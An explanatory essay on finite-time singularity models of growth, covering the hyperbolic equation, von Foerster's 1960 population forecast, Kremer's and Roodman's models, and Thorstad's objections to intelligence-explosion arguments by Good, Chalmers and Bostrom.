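# Objections to the assumptions behind a finite-time technological singularity

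## What a finite-time singularity is and what a model must assume to produce one

A finite-time singularity occurs in a mathematical model when a quantity grows past every finite level before a definite date. The quantity can be the output of an economy, the stock of technology or the capability of a machine. Some models of long-run economic growth and several recent models of AI progress have such a singularity. In the AI models, it comes from a loop in which machines that are good enough at research design better machines, which are then better at research. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

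Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity gets bigger, not on how fast the quantity grows at the start. A quantity that doubles every day has a constant growth rate, so it is still finite on every date. But one that starts out growing at 2 percent a year, slower than many economies, can become infinite by a particular date if its growth rate rises quickly enough as it gets bigger.

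Hardly anyone expects the modelled quantity to actually become infinite. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anybody working on these models does. The economists Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, say that basic physics rules it out, along with endless exponential growth. The dispute is over the weaker claim that real growth might follow such a curve for some time, until land, energy or something else limits it. That could still matter a great deal, because the curve rises so steeply near the end that even a model that fits for only a few years might fit across many orders of magnitude.

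### The basic equation

Strip away the details and many of the models come down to one equation:

dA/dt = c A^(1+ε)

Here A is the quantity of interest, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, c is a positive constant that sets the pace, and ε (epsilon) is the exponent minus one. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c A^ε. If ε is zero, that rate is c, and A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If ε is positive, the rate rises as A rises, so A grows faster than exponentially. If ε is negative, the rate falls as A rises, so A grows more slowly than exponentially but never stops growing.

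To find A at a given date, collect the A terms on one side and integrate from the starting level A0. For any ε other than zero, the result is

A(t) = (A0^(−ε) − ε c t)^(−1/ε)

With ε above zero, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the date

t* = 1 / (ε c A0^ε)

Because the bracket carries a negative exponent, A goes to infinity as the bracket goes to zero. That date is the singularity.

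The path of A depends heavily on ε. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.02 a year, so that A initially grows at 2 percent a year whatever the value of ε.

| Year | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 49 | 50 | 2.81 | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| 50 | infinite | 2.87 | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| 100 | – | 9.31 | 7.39 | 4 |
| 250 | – | 1,024 | 148 | 12.3 |
| 450 | – | 10 billion | 8,103 | 30.3 |
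| 500 | – | infinite | 22,026 | 36 |

With ε = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. With ε = 0.1, the first doubling takes about 33 years and each later one takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, which still produces a singularity, but only after 500 years. Over the first 50 years, this path is almost indistinguishable from plain exponential growth (a 2.87-fold increase against a 2.72-fold one). An ε this small could therefore be very hard to detect in fifty years of data, even though it determines whether the model ever reaches infinity.

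Economists call growth with ε above zero hyperbolic. It is a kind of superexponential growth, which means its percentage rate keeps rising. Under this equation, superexponential growth always reaches a singularity, but under other equations it may never reach one.

The general test is simple to state. Suppose A grows at some rate f(A) that depends only on its current level and is always positive. The time A needs for each small step upward is the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up all the steps from A0 to infinity gives

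t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

and there is a singularity exactly when this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It depends on f at every level up to infinity, which no finite stretch of observation can cover.

### Type I and Type II explosions

Writers have used "technological singularity" for more than one kind of event. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. On their reading, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge was predicting something of Type II in 1993, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, seems to have had Type I in mind.

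A quantity might grow by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on forever. Its growth rate has no upper limit, and within a few years the quantity is too large to have any practical meaning. But it is still finite in every month, so this is Type I.

The basic equation cannot produce a Type I explosion. The growth rate is constant when ε = 0, and any ε above zero produces a Type II explosion. A modeller who wants a Type I explosion has to use a different function or add a second input that grows on its own.

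### The idea production function

Nothing in the basic equation explains why a gain in technology should speed up the next gain. Growth economists fill that hole with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the research going in and the technology already there. The version that most of this debate uses goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow at a faster percentage rate. Jones argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fits it. In the notation now common, its central equation is

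dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The technology gained in a year depends on research labour L, the existing level of technology A, and a constant δ (delta) for how productive researchers are. Whether the model produces a finite-time singularity depends on the equation's two exponents.

λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more research effort at one time. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only about 41 percent more, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

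β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β) for a given research effort. So if β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can deliver. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates the effect with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2010. The pace was steady, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s.

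With a constant number of human researchers, this is the basic equation with ε = −β, and growth keeps slowing forever. Steady exponential growth requires a growing research workforce and, in the long run, a growing population. If the workforce grows at rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β. The model produces no singularity because better technology does not increase the number of researchers.

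### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all of the research. Let C be the computing power devoted to it, and let A stand for the efficiency of the AI software, that is, how much research labour each unit of computing power yields. Total research labour is then

L = C A

and putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (C A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

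If C is fixed, so that no new chips arrive, then δ C^λ is constant and the model reduces to the basic equation with ε = λ − β. The model has a singularity if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though machines do all the work.

The reason is that doubling A has two opposing effects on the growth rate. It doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve by 2^β. In this equation, the growth rate therefore rises with every doubling if 2^λ is larger and falls with every doubling if 2^β is larger.

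Researchers often state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with r above 1 meaning acceleration. The ratio determines whether the model has a singularity, but not when. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2 and ε is 0.1, and if A initially grows at 100 percent a year, the singularity comes after 10 years. With λ = 0.06, β = 0.05 and the same initial growth rate, r is still 1.2, but ε is 0.01 and the singularity comes after 100 years. This makes the date hard to forecast, because the usual data determine the ratio much more precisely than they determine λ or β separately. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, point out that the best-known estimates of λ/β do not show whether both numbers are very high or very low.

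Trammell and Korinek also reach the same threshold with an economic model in which the researchers are machines. These machines count as capital, and the stock of capital grows with output. Better technology raises output, more output pays for more machines, and the machines improve the technology. With the population held constant, the exponent is again 1 + λ − β.

A version in Jones (2021) requires only part of the research to be automated. Machines perform a share α (alpha) of the research tasks, people do the rest, the population grows, and λ is set to 1. Jones puts the threshold for a singularity at α ≥ β, but α must be strictly greater than β. If the two are equal, the growth rate rises without limit as the population grows, although technology is finite at every date, so the result is a Type I explosion.

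In the software model, A stands for efficiency, so an infinite A would mean that an unlimited number of AI researchers of a given ability could run on the same chips. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound on an intelligence explosion proper, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

### The six assumptions

The derivation is short, and it is easy to miss how much it assumes. The models and objections in this debate involve six assumptions.

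1. The power law holds at every scale. The exponent 1 + ε has to stay above one from today's level of A all the way up. A model-builder may have evidence for it over a factor of ten or a thousand, and the equation extends the same exponent to every level beyond that.

2. Research effort grows with its own product. In the software model this is the step L = C A, by which a more efficient AI is automatically a larger workforce. In economic models the link usually runs through money: Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe a loop in which higher output finances further research.

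3. Returns outpace rising difficulty. In the one-equation model this is the condition that λ exceeds β. Models with several kinds of research have longer formulas, but these too compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

4. No essential input stays scarce. Research may need chips, experiments, data and human judgement as well as AI labour, and some of these may grow slowly or not at all. The question is how easily one input replaces another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution; below 1, the scarcer input limits the whole. The step L = C A treats software efficiency as a perfect replacement for chips, so that a fixed stock of them slows progress by a constant factor and never caps it.

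5. Any amount of effort can be used at once. In the term L^λ, a value of λ below 1 discounts extra researchers, but progress still rises without limit as their number grows. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts this with ordinary production. A second factory can always double the output of the first, while a second research team may only repeat work that the first has already done.

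6. Feedback is immediate. In the basic equation the rate of progress at any moment depends on the level of A at that same moment, so an improvement is at work as soon as it exists. Ord gives the name generation time to the time that one round of the loop takes, and the equation in effect sets it to zero. In the example with ε = 1, where the first doubling takes 25 years, the twentieth takes about 25 minutes and the thirtieth about a second and a half.

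## The population equation that put infinity in November 2026

The best-known early forecast of a finite-time singularity concerned human population rather than technology. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates that went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion. This is one of the few models of its kind that can be checked against its predicted date.

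### The 1960 fit

The three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They started from the usual model of animal populations, in which growth slows as numbers rise because individuals compete for food and space. That model fits fruit flies in milk bottles well. But people can communicate, they argued, and so can form "coalitions" against nature. A larger human population might then be better at removing hazards and improving its living conditions, and would grow faster. They wrote this as

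dN/dt = a0 N^(1+1/k)

where N is the number of people and a0 and k are constants to estimate. This is the basic equation with ε = 1/k. They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and a least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t as the calendar year. Since k is 0.99, ε is about 1.01. The data points typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve.

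The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so nobody could have meant the exact day seriously. The day was von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls it a joke. The press also made light of the prediction, with Science News publishing *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) two weeks after the paper. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to the journal *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and von Foerster and his two co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion in their reply.

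The table compares the formula's values with United Nations population estimates, rounded. The last column gives the yearly growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate required by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
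| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 | 53% |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. According to the mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still higher than the formula predicted as late as 1994. By 2025 the formula's prediction was too high by a factor of almost 12. The margin of error does not explain the gap, because moving the singularity 5.5 years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 25 billion people in 2025.

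The growth rate showed that the formula was failing long before the population total did. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required 1.7 percent in 1968, so the population was then growing faster than the formula required. The rate then fell when it should have risen, and about 25 years later the population itself dropped below the curve.

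### Kremer's loop

A "coalition" is a vague mechanism. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer worked out a more exact one with three links.

More people make more ideas. Anyone can use an idea without using it up, so a better plough invented by one farmer can help all the others. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, the growth rate of technology A is proportional to population:

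(dA/dt) / A = g N

where g is a constant for how inventive people are.

Ideas raise the food supply. Output is Y = A N^α, with α below 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before.

In the world that Thomas Malthus described, any income above subsistence leads to more surviving children, until income per person is back at subsistence. Output per person, A N^(α−1), therefore stays constant, so population N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, a 1 percent improvement in technology A eventually supports about 3 percent more people.

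Putting the three together gives

dN/dt = g N² / (1−α)

which is the basic equation with ε = 1. Twice the people make technology grow twice as fast, and population then grows twice as fast as well.

Kremer also fitted the model to a population series going back a million years. Using figures up to 1960, he estimated ε at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind the essay already mentioned.

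The simple version leaves out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. Adding it does less damage to the loop than one might expect. If the whole population counts as research labour in the idea production function, the exponent for technology becomes

ε = λ/(1−α) − β

When α is 2/3, a singularity occurs if λ/β is above 1/3. For software research on a fixed stock of chips, the ratio must be above 1. The threshold is lower for the population loop because each gain in technology produced a more than proportional gain in people.

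### The link that broke

The third link failed because people had fewer children, not more, as countries grew richer, which demographers call the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the UN figures Roodman cites. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology makes skills more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

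The other two links remained, since people still had ideas and ideas still raised output. Gross world product, the total output of all countries, doubled between 2000 and 2019. But the extra output no longer led to a proportional increase in the number of people who could have new ideas. Without that feedback, the idea production function does not produce a singularity.

Growth in world output has accelerated over ten thousand years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reconciles these seemingly conflicting trends by adding the demographic transition to a model in which growth leads to faster growth.

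Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for something close to what happened. They thought technology would keep preventing starvation, as it always had, but that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death". So they proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Their equation had no term for governments or families deciding to limit births.

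### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped following the curve, but output may not have. Output is arguably the better measure, since a rich society can put more into research than a poor one of the same size. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a series of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, calculated from 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

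Earlier writers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such data and treated every departure from it as error. Roodman wanted a model in which accidents have consequences, so that a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows. He borrowed the mathematics of random paths that economists use to price stock options. In rough form, the growth rate of output Y is

growth rate = s Y^B + δ + random shock

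where B plays the part of ε, s sets the pace, and δ covers steady decay or growth from outside the loop. A shock at one moment changes Y, and the changed Y alters growth from then on. Roodman then looked for the parameter values that made the actual history most likely.

His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is well below the value of 1 in the simple Kremer model, but any value above zero leads to a singularity. He had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible, but it remained almost certain. In the fitted model, starting from output in 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69.

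Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own tests cast doubt on that. For each date, he refitted the model to earlier data only, simulated thousands of futures, and looked at where actual output ranked among them. If the model were right, actual output's percentile rank should scatter evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and four values in a row since 1990 were low. Growth in the industrial revolution was faster than the model could easily produce, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

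World output has recently grown much more slowly than the hyperbolic path implies. On any such path, the annual growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of ε and the years left. With ε at 0.55 and 28 years to go, output should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Its doubling between 2000 and 2019 works out to an average of 3.7 percent a year.

The projected date has also moved later. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data pushed it back 16 years, to 2047. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, which resembles the population curve in the decades after 1968, though a long pause in an accelerating trend would look the same for a while.

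Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks the model leaves out factors that would matter near the end, such as the time innovations take to spread and the limits of natural resources. When he added a resource that growth depletes, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. He sees AI as the most likely route to another burst of growth.

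### Are the old data good enough?

All of this assumes that growth was accelerating before modern times. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the evidence and found very little support for that. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded datasets, some of them archaeological, were if anything slightly inconsistent with a steady hyperbolic trend. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single jump from one kind of economy to another fits the data at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does. If that is what happened, history gives much less reason to expect further acceleration.

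In a reply to the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano conceded that the figures between 1 CE and 1500 CE are too noisy to use. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE could account for the apparent speed-up over the preceding ten thousand years, and real errors could easily be larger. But he did not think that separate jumps should be the default explanation. A model with three exponential phases has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits badly after 1500, when the data are best.

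Roodman's series is particularly weak here because he had estimates of income per person for only a few dates before 1500 and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose along with population. Much of the early output series is therefore the population series again. He reran the model with the oldest figures 2.7 times higher and then 2.7 times lower, adjusting later figures less, and the median date only moved to 2043 and 2050. The test is reassuring about a consistent bias, but it is little help in judging scattered errors because it moves all the old figures in the same direction.

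Roodman replied that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1), while a singularity only requires B above zero. He also argued that jumps in growth do not rule out a singularity. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled history as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and projected a next phase in which output doubles within days or weeks. If each phase is shorter than the one before by a similar factor, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. But only two or three such jumps have occurred, which is very little to extrapolate from, and Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more.

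Yakovenko's recent refit, which uses population data up to 2023, falls somewhere between the two camps. He found slowly accelerating growth until about 1700, then a much steeper hyperbola until about 2000. The pace of growth roughly quadrupled at the switch. The steep curve points to a singularity in 2030, close to the 2026 date predicted in 1960, but the earlier curve points to 3130.

This undercuts the 1960 calculation by von Foerster and colleagues that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A forecaster in 1700 would have missed by about a thousand years, according to Yakovenko's fit. If the early data are as poor as Garfinkel thinks, they cannot support Charlemagne's forecast either.

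Garfinkel seems to be right that the data for the period before 1500 cannot distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few jumps. The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* defends the accelerating pattern but still calls the fit ambiguous.

### Machines in place of people

The usual defence of the feedback idea accepts that the loop stopped and argues that AI could restart it. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the population slowdown as the cancellation of the singularity, because growth stopped producing more researchers. AI might restore that link by turning money into researchers directly. A richer society does not have more children, but it can build more computers, and those could add to the supply of new ideas if they can do research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a month before the date predicted by the 1960 equation,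 that hyperbolic growth was back, now as a hypothesis about software.

The argument is right that an economy can produce more machines as it grows, which is no longer true of people in rich countries. But the argument holds only if AI can replace researchers in all their work. If AI only helps them, the supply of people still limits growth.

Restoring the link is also not enough for a singularity, because the software loop needs a higher λ/β than the population loop did. Even if the population loop ran for thousands of years, that would not show that the software loop can run. The values of λ and β could also be quite different for software than they were for farming.

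### What the passed date refutes

Population did not keep growing in proportion to its own square, and no reasonable adjustment of the constants makes the 1960 curve fit. The arrival of 13 November 2026 added almost nothing to the evidence against the extrapolation, since the growth rate had already been falling for more than half a century.

The feedback mechanism, by contrast, is a conditional claim. If more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output leads to more people, then growth accelerates. When higher output stopped leading to more people, population growth stopped accelerating, as the model would predict. The failed date is not evidence that a larger population produces fewer ideas, or that a machine-based loop would be slow.

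The equation fit two thousand years of population data with a typical error of 7 percent and stayed roughly on schedule for more than three decades after publication, but neither fact indicated that the loop was about to fail. It failed because the rising wealth it produced changed how many children people wanted. A loop made of machines would not fail in that way, but it could have some other dependence that only appears once growth has gone far enough.

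The mechanism survives the failed date, but that doesn't count as support for it. For support, one would want to see its links at work separately, for example by comparing regions that had little contact before 1500. Roodman considered this but gave up because Eurasia dominates the world total, so studying it alone changes little, and the series for the Americas is too short and uncertain to model.

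## The philosophical case for self-improving machines and Thorstad's objections

The idea that machines could take over the feedback loop from people is older than the growth models that now describe it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought the step up from human level would be cheap. When a critic said that building a machine as clever as a man was pointless, since human brains are easier to make in the usual way, Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

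Good's argument doesn't specify a growth rate. It shows at most that each machine can design a better successor, and an endless series of improvements can still add up to very little. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent better than its human designer, the second is 5 percent better than the first, the third is 2.5 percent better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Then no machine in the series is more than about 21 percent better than the human designer. The argument for an explosion needs further assumptions about how big the gains are and how long each one takes.

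### Adding a growth rate

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can then design one that is 10 percent more intelligent again. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10 percent increases are enough.

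Proportionality alone does not produce a singularity, because it doesn't determine how long each generation takes. If every generation takes a year, growth is only exponential. Chalmers reaches infinity in finite time by adding a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose machine researchers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of their processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each doubling also raises intelligence by 10 percent, the first ten generations take almost four years, and the other 39 follow in less than a day and a half.

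Chalmers thinks the laws of physics prevent intelligence from growing to infinity. He uses "singularity" for any intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything diverges. He concludes that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within decades, and perhaps within years, unless something like a war or a deliberate ban intervened.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), puts effort and difficulty into one equation:

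dI/dt = O / R

I is the machine's intelligence. O is optimisation power, the quality-adjusted design effort going into it. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once the machine does its own research, O rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, I grows exponentially. A singularity requires R to fall as I rises, and Bostrom considers a case in which R equals 1/I.

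In that case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18, as Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. These figures assume that human developers alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months and that the machine starts out contributing as much effort as they do. Infinite intelligence is a result of this worked example, whereas Bostrom forecasts that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take somewhere between minutes and years.

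In the notation of the idea production function, both of Bostrom's cases have λ = 1. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1, and recalcitrance of 1/I corresponds to β = 0, which means that a given percentage improvement never gets harder to make. That is a very strong assumption, but any β below 1 would also produce a singularity.

### Four reasons for doubt

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks all of these growth assumptions lack support. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is coherent and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone believing in growth becoming literally infinite.

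Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He argues that sustained hyperbolic or even exponential growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, implausible before one looks at the evidence, and that a few suggestive considerations cannot make it credible. This seems right for the claims he has in mind, since a takeoff within days would need very strong evidence. It has less force against smaller claims, such as a few years of unusually fast progress. The situation has also changed a little since he wrote. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes researchers who are beginning to use AI to speed up their own work. Some observers see this as the first stage of Good's loop, and others as something more mundane. Either way, it is evidence about how the loop starts, and Thorstad's doubt is about how long it could keep accelerating.

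His second reason is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad also notes that the research effort behind each doubling under Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, a figure from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem. They may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but the easy discoveries will be gone for them too.

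Growth economists accept the evidence but deny that it is decisive, because the loop can accelerate despite diminishing returns as long as λ exceeds β. Davidson and colleagues find a similar condition when several kinds of research feed one another. Thorstad correctly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but growth in the machine workforce also compounds over those cycles.

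Moore's law shows that even an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with acceleration. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, or about 14 percent per doubling. In the idea production function, this makes β/λ about 0.19 and r about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Because transistors are not researchers, this does not show that a loop in chip design would explode.

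Thorstad knows that growth models already include diminishing returns, and he presents them as a reason for doubt, not a disproof. But how much doubt they justify depends on how fast returns diminish in the relevant research, which has to be measured. For AI software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the evidence suggests feedback could outpace diminishing returns. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not a sound objection to the feedback loop.

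Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Research that depends on new hardware needs mines, factories and power plants, and nobody expects building them to become thousands of times faster overnight. Thorstad first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and later that one is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The second claim holds only if the bottleneck is permanent. A permanent bottleneck limits the speed of research and so rules out a singularity, but if the limit were ten times today's speed, a decade of research would still take only a year.

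Bottlenecks may not be permanent, however. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, they do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. But Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points to a bottleneck within AI research. Copies of a digital researcher use the same chips as the experiments they plan, so if their ideas are no better than those of the best people, it makes sense to run no copies at all. Thorstad's third reason therefore depends on which inputs will stay scarce, a question his paper does not try to answer.

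Physical limits, Thorstad's fourth reason, matter less than they might seem. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes circuits overheat, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a limit, but sees little reason to think human intelligence is near it. Software can also improve without smaller transistors. Physical limits rule out growth to infinity, which hardly anyone defends, but they don't show how far below those limits growth would slow.

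### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also argues that it would be absurd if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent.

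The evidence from performance depends on the scale used. Chess and Go strength are measured in Elo points, and every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that if proportionality holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic one. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much more AI research a better machine can do, and none of the measures used in the five fields captures that.

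Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a metric that does grow exponentially. A later candidate is the time horizon, which the research group METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, and it has grown roughly exponentially. It is unclear whether a task twice as long requires twice the intelligence.

Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom also depends on inputs. Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance falls. If capacity doubled every 18 months while effort stayed roughly constant, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay constant, citing figures from Bloom and colleagues, and that intelligence did not double along with hardware. He says that with these corrections, the record points to rising recalcitrance, which would not support even exponential growth.

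Thorstad is right that effort rose eighteen-fold, but his conclusion doesn't follow. That increase is in the effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort per extra unit. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, and the yearly gain rose by about as much. Effort rose only eighteen-fold, so the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom's β of 0 should have been about 0.19, which would still produce a singularity if intelligence kept pace with hardware.

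The outcome therefore depends on Thorstad's other point, about how much more hardware improves research ability. Suppose a machine's research ability rises as the transistor count to the power κ. Ability is proportional to the transistor count when κ = 1 and barely improves with more hardware when κ is near zero. If machines do all the chip research and their number stays fixed, the loop accelerates only when κ is above 0.19, so each doubling of hardware must raise research ability by more than about 14 percent. If ability rises only with the logarithm of hardware, the percentage gain from each doubling keeps shrinking and the loop eventually slows down.

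The slow growth of intelligence is the strongest of Thorstad's five reasons because, combined with even mild diminishing returns, it could stop the acceleration. However, he has less direct evidence for it than for the other four.

### The arguments from brain emulation and from Turing

Bostrom had other grounds for expecting low recalcitrance, and Thorstad's criticism of them holds up well. Programmers could simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain so that it ran faster, train a machine on the whole Library of Congress, or give it better hardware. Thorstad says these are all plausible but give no reason to expect improvements that are both large and sustained. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that machines might start to improve quickly once their general reasoning is good enough. Thorstad regards both suggestions as restatements of the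 hypothesis. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, also found the case for a fast takeoff weak. The participant pointed out that gains from spare hardware and unread text happen only once, so the argument has to rest on a huge increase in the effort going into AI.

Chalmers offers one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and is weak evidence about the thirtieth generation of self-improving machines. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems,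 since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer.

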